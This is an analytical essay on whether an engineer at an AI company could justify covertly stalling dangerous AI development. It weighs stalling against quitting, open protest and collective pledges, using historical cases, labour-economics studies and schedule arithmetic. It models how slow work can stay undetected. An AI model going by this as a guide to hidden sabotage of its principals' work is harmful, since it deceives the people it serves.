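# Stalling Dangerous Technology from Inside an Organisation: Covert Delay and the Law of Holes

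## What stalling from inside means

Stalling is deliberately delaying a project while appearing to work on it in good faith. It is the mildest hidden form of sabotage, and people consider it when they come to think their employer is building something dangerous. Historians still argue over whether German physicists stalled their country's atomic bomb project during the Second World War, and staff and critics of AI companies now debate whether anyone there should stall.

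Suppose an engineer works for a company that trains large AI models. She runs the software that spreads each training run over thousands of chips. About forty colleagues cannot start their experiments until her part works, and only one other person understands it well. She believes that the model planned for next year could do catastrophic harm and that the company will build it anyway. She can object, strike, quit, or stay and work slowly.

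Objecting may change nothing. In *why i left google deepmind*, a former employee of Google's AI laboratory describes spending several months asking senior people to help hold it to its commitment against autonomous weapons. Nearly all of them declined. A reply in the discussion of *stop pushing the bus* describes a different problem with strikes. An employer can end a strike over pay by paying more, but an engineer who refuses to make AI more capable until safety research catches up is asking the company to wait years for the work it hired her to do. The company can move her or let her go, but it has nothing to offer that would persuade her to resume that work.

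She could also quit and say why. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A commenter on *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* thought his departure was valuable partly because it led other employees to reveal more information. All of this is open resistance, meaning opposition that the employer can see.

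The remaining choice also has advocates. *OpenAI employees*, a 2026 post written after OpenAI took on military work that Anthropic had refused, told OpenAI's staff that they had no duty to resign, only a duty to stop doing good work.

### The law of holes

The law of holes is the adage that someone who finds themselves in a hole should stop digging. Doyle (2010), in *When you're in a hole*, notes that British publications often call it "Healey's Law", after the Labour politician Denis Healey, who popularised it. Healey probably did not invent it. Horn (2010), in *Stop digging*, cites a find from the American Dialect Society's mailing list, a Wall Street Journal article of 16 September 1977 in which an unnamed official suggested that President Carter's administration, then defending its budget director Bert Lance, needed to learn "the rule of holes". Shapiro (2015), in *a good one that Fred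 has missed*, doubts Healey's authorship because of that line and an older one in the Washington Post of 1911. O'Toole (2010), in *Proverb*, quotes the 1911 line, which mocked the politician William Jennings Bryan for going on to "blindly dig it deeper" where a wise man would have stopped.

Healey did apply the adage to a dangerous technology. In a House of Commons debate in June 1983, recorded in Hansard's *Foreign Affairs and Defence*, he argued that the United States and the Soviet Union already held far more nuclear weapons than they needed, in rough balance. He said new missiles would tempt each side to strike first in a crisis, and the smaller ones would be almost impossible for inspectors to count. "When one is in a hole one should stop digging," he told the House, and he asked for a freeze on new nuclear systems on both sides. Later that year the American congressman Edward Markey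 quoted Healey's law in a newspaper article headlined "Let's Delay the Missile Deployment", which Popik lists in *When you’re in a hole, stop digging*. Both men were asking governments to decide openly.

If the engineer followed the adage literally, she would stop contributing, which means quitting or at least refusing the work. A staller keeps working, but slowly, and stays in the job so that nobody faster can take it over.

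Whether she breaks the rule by stalling depends on what the hole is. If it is her own share in a wrong, she gets out by leaving, and every further day of work, however slow, puts her deeper in. If it is the danger to everybody else, it deepens according to how fast the whole company works. Leaving then helps only to the extent that the company fails to make up for her lost work, and a keen replacement could keep the danger growing at the same rate or faster. To choose between quitting and stalling, she needs to know the counterfactual effect of each (the difference between what happens if she does it and what would have happened otherwise), which she can't work out from the adage.

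Healey's use of the law of holes does not help the engineer much either. He wanted all the diggers to stop at once, under an agreement covering both sides, and he expected each side to follow if the other deployed. One engineer cannot declare such a freeze. O'Toole also observes that, in modern use, the person in the hole knows that he is in one. He contrasts this with an American folktale, published in 1889, in which a rabbit tricks some frogs into digging until they can no longer jump out. The engineer thinks she knows she is in a hole, but her managers may think the same work is useful.

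"Law of holes" is not a standard name for stalling. Proverb collectors cite the phrase being used about politicians, budgets and missiles. *OpenAI employees* does not use it, and nobody seems to have used it in print for stalling.

### Three conditions, and some neighbours

A person stalls when she intends a project to finish later than it otherwise would, conceals that intention from her employer, and stays in the job. Staying matters because the strategy works partly by occupying a post. She hides her purpose, but everyone may be able to see that the work is late, and her manager may even have a theory about why.

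Several kinds of conduct resemble stalling closely enough to cause confusion.

| Conduct | What the engineer might do | Intends delay? | Conceals that aim? | Stays in the job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling | Takes longer than she needs and lets her manager believe that the work is hard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest caution | Asks for three more weeks of tests because she doubts the software, and says so | No, she intends safety | No such aim | Yes |
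| Work-to-rule | Announces with her colleagues that they will do what their contracts require and no more | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whistleblowing | Gives a regulator evidence that the company has hidden a risk | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Ordinary slacking | Works slowly because the job bores her | No | No such aim | Yes |
| Physical sabotage | Secretly wrecks a machine that the project needs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

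Physical sabotage also meets all three conditions, so those conditions alone do not distinguish it from stalling. A staller works more slowly than she could, while a saboteur destroys something that already exists and may hurt someone.

Caution and stalling can look identical for weeks. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the engineer would do if every test passed on the first morning. A cautious engineer would be relieved and release the software, while a staller would need another reason to wait. Mixed motives are common, but an engineer who would have asked for the same tests anyway is not stalling just because she welcomes the extra weeks.

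Slacking differs from stalling only in intent. Outside observers, such as a manager with a late delivery or a historian with an archive, can't tell which it was from slow work alone. Whistleblowing is easier to distinguish from stalling because, even if the whistleblower hides her name, the employer learns that somebody objects when the regulator she spoke to calls.

Work-to-rule caused the most confusion in the replies to *OpenAI employees*. One commenter complained that the others seemed never to have heard of it. Another distinguished it from dishonest sabotage because a worker can do it without outright lying, and read the post mainly as advice to do no more than the job demands, which would be a kind of work-to-rule. But some of the suggestions involved pretence, and the post did not include any suggestion that staff tell OpenAI they were protesting. Unannounced work-to-rule that aims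 to cause delay is stalling, even if the worker never says anything false.

### Why anyone would want delay

Delay is valuable mainly for what happens in the time gained, such as safety research catching up, governments writing rules, or new evidence changing the minds of the people in charge. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people who fear extinction from AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly, and that societies quite often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. Her examples include nuclear energy and human cloning. She also gives an example of caution doing harm, in which American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Two decades ago, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated on utilitarian assumptions that cutting the risk of extinction by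 one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years, because the future at stake is so much longer. His calculation assumes that delay reduces the risk, and Grace lists reasons to doubt this. Slowing careful developers may let reckless ones get ahead, safety work may go best when dangerous systems are close at hand, and advanced AI might itself reduce other threats. Some people inside the industry now want delay too. Axios reports that AI executives and researchers are asking governments, rivals and outside institutions for restraint that they feel unable to exercise alone, and quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd.

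Wanting delay is very different from wanting covert stalling. Almost all the methods on Grace's list of ways to slow AI down are open, such as persuading researchers and funders, agreeing on precautions, and regulating the supply of computing power. She suspects that people avoid the subject partly because it makes them think of industrial sabotage.

### The argument in five premises

The case for stalling over open resistance needs all of the following:

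1. Open resistance gets the person replaced, at little cost to the project.
2. Slow work in a key position, a role that holds up other people's work and that others cannot easily cover, delays the project more.
3. Delaying the project delays the technology.
4. The delay can stay hidden for long enough.
5. The danger justifies the deception.

People raise the claim about replacement most readily. A commenter on *do you work at an ai lab please quit* expected an employee's successor to be almost as good at the work and to care far less about the risk, and added that a strike at that moment would only get the strikers fired. The commenter concluded that worried staff should stay so that they are there when many of them try to talk management into a pause. An employee can do that while working honestly at full speed. Replaceability is therefore a reason to stay, but the argument for stalling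 also needs the claim about key positions.

Open refusal also might not lead to replacement. The commenter on *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* guessed that a company would usually sideline such a person, since firing her would create a martyr and keeping her would lose only some of her usefulness. If so, the engineer could become less productive without deceiving anybody, and she would gain much less by hiding. Abdalla, in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, is more pessimistic about open action because technology companies have become more willing to retaliate and workers' successes have become rarer. Refusing as a group might help, since a company that can replace one engineer in a season may not be able to replace a department. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers would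 walk out only if a stated condition were met.

Some invented figures show how the claims about replacement, key positions and concealment depend on one another. Suppose the engineer quits, her post stays empty for three months, and her successor works at half speed for the next six. The company loses six months of her work. Now suppose she stays, works at 70 per cent of her normal pace, and nobody finds her out. The company loses three tenths of a month's work every month, so she needs twenty months to delay the project as much as quitting would. If the project has one year left, she would therefore slow it more by quitting. Staying would slow it more if a successor could start the next day at full speed. Grace warns against treating every finite obstacle as nothing, and the same care applies to replacement, which takes a definite time and costs a definite amount.

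Lost work may not delay a project's completion, because slack elsewhere may absorb it. Even a project that finishes late delays the technology only if no rival builds it first. One reply to *OpenAI employees* worried that slower research at OpenAI would let Google DeepMind or Elon Musk's company xAI win. The same commenter thought it far worse to slow down the research meant to make AI safe, so it also matters which part of the project the engineer slows.

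The moral premise depends on the factual ones, because a deception that delays nothing has no benefit to weigh against the lie. It also depends on how well the engineer has judged the danger. If she stalls covertly instead of objecting openly, her colleagues have no chance to tell her that she is mistaken.

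## Whether open resistance only gets people replaced

The case for stalling has as its first premise that open resistance gets a person replaced with little harm to the project. This assumes that employers remove people who object and can easily replace them. Either assumption can be false even if the other is true. A company might dismiss an objector and struggle without her, or keep one it could easily have replaced. It might also give in to her objection, in which case she has achieved more than she could have by working slowly.

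### What an employer loses with one worker

Unexpected deaths show how replaceable workers are more reliably than resignations do, because deaths hit firms more or less at random, while people often quit firms that are already in trouble. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to compare about 34,000 small firms in which a worker died with similar firms without a death. They left out anyone who had been in hospital or off sick for long in the previous five years, so that employers had little warning. In the first year after a death, the firms had on average 0.34 fewer workers than they would otherwise have had. In the second year the gap was 0.12, and after that the researchers could no longer detect one.

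These firms, all with fewer than 30 staff, were therefore most of the way back to normal size in one year and fully back in two to three. They were selective about whom they hired. Only about 11 per cent of the extra hiring was in a different broad occupation from the dead worker's, and the recruits were older and more experienced than the people the firms would otherwise have hired.

Replacement was expensive, though. A firm that could hire an equally good outsider at once would have no reason to pay its remaining staff more after a death. In fact their pay rose by about 0.7 per cent in the following year, and Jäger and colleagues worked back from that rise to the cost of recruiting. In the simplest version of their model, a firm sets pay so that

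w_I − w_m = [η / (1 + η)] × c′

Here w_I is the pay of an existing worker, w_m is the pay of a new one, c′ is the cost of recruiting one more person, and η measures how strongly extra pay affects whether people stay. They estimate η at 0.3 to 0.4, which implies a recruiting cost of roughly four euros for each euro a firm pays above the market rate to keep someone. Across several versions of the model, they put the cost of replacing a worker at 65 to 278 per cent of a year's salary, while surveys of employers usually put it at about a month's pay.

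The headcounts are more reliable than the costs, which depend heavily on the model's assumptions. One alternative fits German profit margins better and gives a cost of 440 per cent of salary, but it also implies that new recruits earn negative wages.

The German data are not very clear about scarce specialists. When a worker died, colleagues in the same occupation gained €187 a year where few people in the area shared that occupation and €122 where many did, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. When managers or highly skilled workers died, the pay of colleagues in other occupations fell. Perhaps those colleagues had depended on the dead person and were worth less to the firm without her, as one would expect if she held a key position. Jäger and colleagues had too few such deaths to measure the effect precisely. They also had no suitable data on revenue or productivity, so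 they could count the replacements but not judge how well they did the job.

Research on scientists comes closer to measuring that. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed down. The scientists had 47 co-authors on average, so if the fall was spread evenly, each death removed the equivalent of two to four co-authors' work as well as the scientist's own. Output fell further among co-authors who worked on similar topics. It did not fall further among those whose dead colleague had been well connected to funding bodies, which suggests that co-authors had lost a source of ideas rather than a patron. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, found a larger effect among American inventors. Eight years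 after an inventor's early death, co-inventors' patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15 per cent, mainly because of losses in close-knit teams.

Whole fields recover better than teams do. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the subfields in which 452 leading life scientists were working when they died. After the deaths, the scientists' former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in those subfields. Outsiders who had never worked with them published 8.6 per cent more, and there were enough of these outsiders to make up the whole loss by the fifth year. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leading scientists while they were alive.

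So a team can be worse off for years after losing someone, while her field advances without her, possibly faster. For the engineer in the opening example, who wants to prevent a technology, the field's recovery matters more than her team's. But the result may not carry over to AI. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to fields that need huge teams and expensive equipment, and training a large AI model needs both. Life scientists also publish their methods, so an outsider can continue a dead scientist's work, whereas an AI company keeps much of what its engineers know secret.

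Deaths also differ from resignations. An employer probably loses more from a death than from an orderly resignation, because a dead colleague gives no notice and trains no successor. But an engineer who resigns can take her skill to a rival, and if she says why she is leaving, she may persuade others to leave too, an effect none of these studies could measure.

### People who objected alone

Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the first atomic bomb, fits the premise well. Rotblat was a Polish physicist who joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb only to deter Germany from using one, and when he learned late that year that the Germans had given up trying to build one, he asked to leave. As he recalled in an essay four decades later, security officers confronted him with a file accusing him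 of spying, which he rebutted. They let him go on condition that he did not discuss his reasons with his colleagues. He said instead that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

Los Alamos tested a bomb about seven months later, and there is no sign that Rotblat's absence delayed it. But he had hardly resisted openly. His departure might have affected the project only by making other physicists ask whether they still had a reason to be there, and he had agreed to keep quiet about that. This condition suggests that the people in charge worried more about his argument than about losing him as a physicist. After the war, when the bomb had already been built, he campaigned against nuclear weapons for half a century and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

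James Doyle, a political scientist who specialised in nuclear safeguards, spoke up at the same laboratory and lost his job. He had worked there since 1997. In February 2013 the journal *Survival* published his article calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Reviewers at the laboratory had cleared it in advance. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014), a scientist in the weapons directorate then complained, and a senior manager heard that a congressional committee staffer also had concerns. Three trained reviewers re-examined the article and found nothing secret. The laboratory's chief classification officer overruled them and declared the article classified, although anyone could read it online.

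Security staff purged drafts from Doyle's home computer. Managers suspended his clearance for a month and withdrew his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes. He complained to ethics officers and to a federal whistleblower office, without success. On 8 July 2014, a day after the Center for Public Integrity asked the government about the dispute, the laboratory dismissed him. It told him he was part of a round of layoffs, but he calls the dismissal retaliation.

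The timing makes Doyle's account easy to believe, although his former supervisor said that money for work like his had become hard to find. Either way, the case is only evidence about how employers treat critics. Doyle studied ways to verify arms reductions, and the people building weapons did not need him, so his dismissal doesn't show how easily Los Alamos could have replaced someone it relied on.

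Bob Peurifoy had a much longer dispute with the American nuclear weapons establishment, and his employer promoted him in the middle of it. In 1973 he became director of weapon development at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American bombs. Reports of past accidents convinced him that a fire or a plane crash might set off one of the older weapons, and he wanted the government to refit or retire them. Sandia's management and a senior official in Washington were unreceptive, so Peurifoy's vice-president, Glenn Fowler, described the danger in a formal letter in 1974. After that, officials could no longer plausibly claim not to know about it. A colleague, Stan Spray, showed visitors and officials circuit boards that he had burned in tests. According to one estimate, these briefings had reached more than 5,000 people outside Sandia by 1990.

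New weapons also needed Peurifoy's signature. He and another colleague refused to approve designs until they included the safety devices, and the first bombs with them entered service in 1976. In effect, he used a key position openly. Everybody knew why a weapon was delayed and what would end the delay, so the people who wanted the weapon had a reason to give him what he asked for.

The older weapons took much longer. Sandia made Peurifoy a vice-president in 1983, but the military kept the weapons that worried him most on alert through the 1980s. In 1989 he got half an hour with a visiting senator, John Glenn, who took the matter to the energy secretary. The Washington Post ran articles in 1990 with Peurifoy as a main source, and that June the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered the missile of greatest concern off alert. A panel of physicists backed the safety changes in December. The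 consequences for Peurifoy were modest and included a poor performance rating in 1989. He later told the journalist Eric Schlosser that he regretted not having been braver.

Peurifoy's success is a counterexample to the idea that open objection only gets a person removed, but it is less help to someone who thinks the technology should not exist. He wanted safer bombs, and the government could agree to that and keep building bombs. The engineer is in a similar position if she wants more tests before each training run. But if she wants nobody to train next year's model, she is asking for the work to stop, as Rotblat would have had to. Peurifoy also needed about 17 years, which is too long if she expects the danger within a year.

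### When many people refuse together

A company that loses one engineer can ask her colleagues to train her replacement. In the opening example, only one other person understands the engineer's software. If that colleague also leaves, the replacement has to work it out from the code, so the second departure does far more damage than the first. The same thing happens on a larger scale when a whole team leaves.

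In the German firms, having to search the job market for many people at once raised the cost of each recruit only slightly. Jäger and colleagues model the cost of one more recruit as γ(N/I)^λ, where N/I is the number of new hires for each existing worker and γ sets the general level of cost. They estimate λ at 0.06, which means that a firm hiring ten times as fast pays only about 15 per cent more for each recruit. But the estimate comes from firms that had lost one person out of about fifteen, with the rest still there to train the newcomer. It doesn't cover cases where the people who would do the training have left too. The large, lasting losses that Jaravel and colleagues found in close-knit teams suggest that most of the harm would occur in those cases.

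Google had agreed to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. In 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Other contractors took over the work, and the data company Palantir later built the system that the American military uses under the Maven name. In February 2025, Google dropped the ban on weapons from its principles.

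Later in 2018, Google employees learned from press reports that the company was developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. More than a thousand of them signed a letter of protest, and a senior scientist, Jack Poulson, resigned. Politicians and human rights groups also objected, so the staff were not solely responsible for the outcome. In 2019 Google told Congress that it had ended the project. Nobody took it over, since a censored version of Google was useful mainly to Google, and China had its own search engines.

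In both the Maven and Dragonfly cases, the company gave way to open resistance without dismissing the people who had signed. But the Maven protest only changed who did the work, so Maven is the more relevant case for someone who fears a technology no matter who builds it.

Later protesters at Google fared worse. In November 2019 the company dismissed four employees who had been active in staff campaigns, saying that they had broken its data security rules. In April 2024 it dismissed about fifty after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to Israel's government, and it kept the contract.

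Abdalla counted 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft that American newspapers had reported by March 2025. The actions peaked in the late 2010s and have become less frequent since. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22 per cent, and lawsuits made up 16 per cent. More than a quarter of the actions concerned pay, benefits and employment status, while war and Palestine together accounted for 14 per cent. Abdalla is pessimistic about open action partly because of this kind of retaliation, and partly because of newer contracts that companies cannot cancel under pressure from staff.

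He may well be right, but the count does not show it, because it covers what workers did and not whether they got what they wanted. Editors may also have lost interest in such stories, as Abdalla acknowledges. The claim that successes have become rarer rests mostly on comparing the quick results of 2018 with later campaigns.

Abdalla also asked current and recent employees of the two companies, all of whom had taken part in some action, to compare 37 kinds of action. They saw four at a time and picked the most and least effective, then the most and least risky. They rated malicious compliance, a category that includes minimal effort and collective delays, lowest for impact and close to lowest for risk. Among protests, they rated strikes and disruptive actions at work as both the most effective and the most risky for the worker. They thought quitting in protest was much more effective than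 quitting quietly, and only slightly riskier.

Only five people completed the whole set, and people who have chosen to protest may overrate it. They also rated slow work in general, without considering whether the slow worker held a key position. Still, they have experience of such campaigns, and their ranking is the reverse of what the case for stalling requires.

The largest staff threat to leave an AI company was aimed at reinstating its chief executive, not at slowing development. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might follow him to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

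OpenAI could not have replaced nearly all its staff, and everyone involved knew it. But the employees wanted the company to carry on as before, and so did its investors. Many of the staff also held valuable stakes in the company, and its partner Microsoft was ready to hire them. People who threatened to stop work until AI became safer would have none of those advantages. If the OpenAI staff had carried out their threat, much of the research would presumably have started again at Microsoft.

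### Petitions, pledges and the law at AI companies

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes two of them. Leo Gao compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people had to coordinate to slow the race. Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments might accept catastrophic risks for fear of falling behind. Axios described both as working at OpenAI, so at that point they had not lost their jobs for signing.

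OpenAI also paused training of its own models that summer, but Altman said the breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had forced the pause. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. The wording is close to the petition's title, and perhaps worried staff made it easier for him to talk that way, but he is not reported to have credited them with the pause.

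People who sign a petition keep working, so a company that ignores it loses no labour. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026, proposes adding a threat. Each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months, provided that at least N employees of every leading AI company made the same promise. The proposal leaves both numbers open but names seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two Chinese firms, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Once enough people had signed, a signatory could take leave, walk out, or keep coming to work but work only on safety. Until then, a website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies or the signatories. The idea came partly from biologists who had agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because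 they could not rule out a catastrophe.

Such a pledge is attractive because nobody has to refuse first. A company can deal with objectors who come forward one at a time, but here they would all come forward on the same day. The outcome depends heavily on N. If N is small, the companies can cover for the people who walk out. If it is large, the staff of a single company can prevent the walkout by not signing, and researchers in China may face worse than dismissal if they sign.

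The scheme also faces practical obstacles. The organisers would have to check, without alerting employers, that each signatory worked at a leading company, and the proposer knows of no risk-free way to do that. Many researchers in the United States are on work visas and would have 60 days to find another sponsor if they lost their jobs. The proposer was looking for somebody else to run the scheme.

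One commenter questioned whether researchers still matter enough for a walkout to work. If progress depends mainly on computing power and data, the companies could carry on without many of them. The proposer replied that AI companies still need their researchers, but agreed that researchers may not be able to have a major effect for much longer. If so, both collective refusal and slow work by an individual would become less effective, starting with routine work, which AI systems can take over soonest.

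Some employees who would rather report a danger than refuse to work now have legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

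The Act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer runs the software that training depends on, so she might well not be covered. The Act also doesn't help someone who refuses to work. Another Californian law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but training a powerful model is generally legal, and a company can usually dismiss a person for declining legal work. As Doyle's experience shows, an employee who has an office to complain to may still lose the complaint.

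### When the premise holds

Rotblat's situation is closest to the one the premise describes. He was one physicist among many, he had no allies, and nobody outside the project knew that he had left or why. Open resistance can do more when any of those conditions is different. Others needed Peurifoy's signature, and he had colleagues who backed him. Google's employees acted in large numbers and had newspaper coverage. Even then, dismissal remains a serious risk, as the Nimbus protesters found.

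This weakens the case for stalling, because its first two premises tend to be true of different people. If a company can easily replace the engineer when she refuses, it can usually cover for her when she is slow, so her stalling achieves little. If nobody can cover for her, losing her would hurt the company, which gives her bargaining power she can use openly. She has more of it if she can persuade the one colleague who understands her software to join her.

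Both premises can be true of the same person if the company could replace her fairly quickly once it knew it had to. If she openly refused, her managers would know to start looking for a replacement that day. If she stayed and worked slowly, the post would look filled, and they might not start looking until they had lost months.

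## How one person's delay could delay a technology

The next two premises of the case for stalling are that slow work in a key position delays the project more than open resistance would, and that delaying the project delays the technology.

### When a late task makes a late project

Planners treat a project as a network of tasks, some of which cannot start until others finish. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, sets the earliest date the project can finish. Tasks on other chains have float, which is the time they can slip without delaying that date. In its *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, lists the critical path and float among the things that managers and auditors should check.

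If a task slips by d months, the project finishes later by

max(0, d − float)

In words, the project is late by whatever part of the slip the float does not absorb.

All figures for the engineer's project are invented for illustration. Suppose her software needs twelve months of her work at full speed, the training data take ten months to prepare, and the chips take eight months to arrive and install. The training run needs all three and lasts three months, so the model is ready after fifteen months. Her software is on the critical path and has no float. The data have two months of float and the chips have four, so a colleague who spent six extra weeks on the data would not delay the model.

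Float changes as a project goes on. If the chips arrive in month 16 instead of month 8, everybody has to wait for them, and the engineer's software gains four months of float. She could then deliver it three months late without holding anyone up. A staller therefore needs her task to be the one that everybody is waiting for, and a supplier's delay can change which task that is.

Tasks on the same chain share float, as GAO's *Float Management* explains, so a slip early in the chain leaves less for later tasks. Suppose one person collects the training data, another cleans them, and the two tasks share two months of float. If the collector finishes two months late, the project can still finish on time, but each day the cleaner then loses will delay it by a day. An insider's slow work away from the critical path can therefore contribute to a delay if something else goes wrong too.

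### Why an empty post causes delay

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that putting more people on a late task, the obvious remedy, often fails. Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which he admitted was an outrageous oversimplification. One reason he gave is that somebody who knows the work has to stop doing it to train the newcomers. Another is that larger teams have more to coordinate. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so adding a fourth person to a team of three doubles the pairs from three to six. A third is that some work, such as much of debugging, has to happen in sequence however many people are available.

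In Brooks's example, three people have four months to finish a job, but the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months left, so their manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two keep working. That leaves at least seven person-months of work for five people. On those figures alone, they would finish about 4.4 months after the start, while the original three would have needed five months. Brooks concludes that the larger team would be just as late, because dividing the job again wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. The time lost to training is easy to believe, but whether the extra people would be no help or just less help than hoped depends on the size of the other losses, which he does not estimate.

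Later evidence supports some of this. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote and colleagues studied 201 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that output per person fell as teams grew. On six of their eight measures, people were most productive when they worked alone. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the main analysis with four tools and found the same negative relationship with each. But a correlation between team size and individual output does not test Brooks's law. A team of ten may get more done than a team of five even if each member does less, and nobody can observe how late a particular project would have been without its extra staff. A post at Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, accepts that 36 developers could not do in one month what three do in a year, but disputes the general law drawn from such cases.

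Replacing someone who has left does not make the team larger, so it adds little coordination. But the replacement still needs training, and the one colleague who understands the engineer's software would have to neglect his own work to provide it. Abdel-Hamid (1989), in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, simulated software projects and found that staff turnover and the rate at which a project hires and absorbs newcomers can increase its cost and duration.

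Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, in *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, examined how quickly new developers in eight product groups at Microsoft caught up with existing staff. It often took weeks or months, though the researchers kept the exact times confidential. Newcomers first matched their colleagues in how often they submitted code changes, then in how many lines they changed, and last in how many files they changed, which requires a broader understanding of the product. Mid-level and senior recruits took about 22 per cent longer than beginners to catch up on the number of files, possibly because they had harder work to do. But in one product group 49 per cent of the developers were new, so a large software company is used to taking on new people.

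Losing a whole team is much worse. Brooks (1995), in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, recalled about half a dozen attempts to move a project from one laboratory to another, all of which failed. The new teams in effect started again, even with good documentation and some of the old staff. This is one manager's recollection of a few cases, but it is consistent with the lasting losses in close-knit teams of inventors.

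### Quitting and stalling compared

Suppose the engineer quits. Her post stays empty for three months, and her successor then works at half speed for another three, which is half as long as in the earlier calculation. The project loses 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 months of her work, and because her task has no float, the model is late by the same amount.

Now suppose that she stays and works at 70 per cent of her normal speed for up to twelve months, after which she would go back to full speed. In each of those months there is a 5 per cent chance that her managers discover what she is doing and dismiss her. (The real chance would depend on how well anyone could judge her work.) She is certain to be in her post for the first month, has a 95 per cent chance of still being there for the second, and so on. The expected number of months she spends stalling is

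1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹¹ = (1 − 0.95¹²) / 0.05 ≈ 9.2

She loses three tenths of each month until she is discovered or the year ends, which comes to 2.8 months on average. The chance that her managers discover her during the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. If they do, they have to replace her, which loses 4.5 months, the same as if she had quit. This adds 2.1 months on average. The total is about 4.8 months, allowing for rounding.

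So quitting delays the model by 4.5 months and stalling by an average of 4.8. The difference is about nine days, much less than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

The delay varies widely around this average. She has a 54 per cent chance of not being found out, and in that case she delays the model by 3.6 months, less than if she had quit. If her managers find her out, the delay is between 4.8 and 8.1 months, because the company has to fill her post after already losing time to her slow work. In this example, stalling delays the model more than quitting at once only if the company ends up having to replace her anyway.

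The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the average delay to the finished model in months.

| What changes | Quitting | Stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| A successor starts the next day at full speed | 0 | 2.8 |
| Her colleague does half of her work while the post is empty | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| The post stays empty for six months | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| She works at 90 per cent of normal speed | 4.5 | 3.0 |
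| Nobody ever finds her out | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Late chips give her task four months of float | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Replacement time has the largest effect. If the project loses R months replacing her, quitting delays it by R months and stalling delays it by about 2.8 + 0.46R months. Stalling therefore causes more delay than quitting only when R is below about 5.1 months.

This is a problem for the second premise. Holding a key position makes both stalling and quitting more effective, because the person's work is hard for others to cover either way. If the position is key enough, quitting becomes the more effective option.

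In the last row, a year of undetected stalling sets the work back 3.6 months, but four months of float absorb all of it. The average delay of one month comes entirely from the cases in which her managers dismiss her.

### How managers win time back

The calculation also assumes that everybody else follows the original plan while one task falls behind. But according to GAO, managers tend to respond to delays by adding resources or authorising overtime. They can do this without knowing why the work is late, so a staller's delay can shrink even if nobody discovers what she is doing.

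Managers would also look at her task first. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* advises them to concentrate on the critical path, and GAO's *Best Practice 7* describes the tasks with the least float as the greatest risk to the schedule. Managers can also use the float of other tasks to find help, as GAO's *Best Practices Checklist* mentions. In the example, the people preparing the data have two months to spare, so some of them could move to the engineer's software. If Brooks is right, they would need training first and might achieve little for a while.

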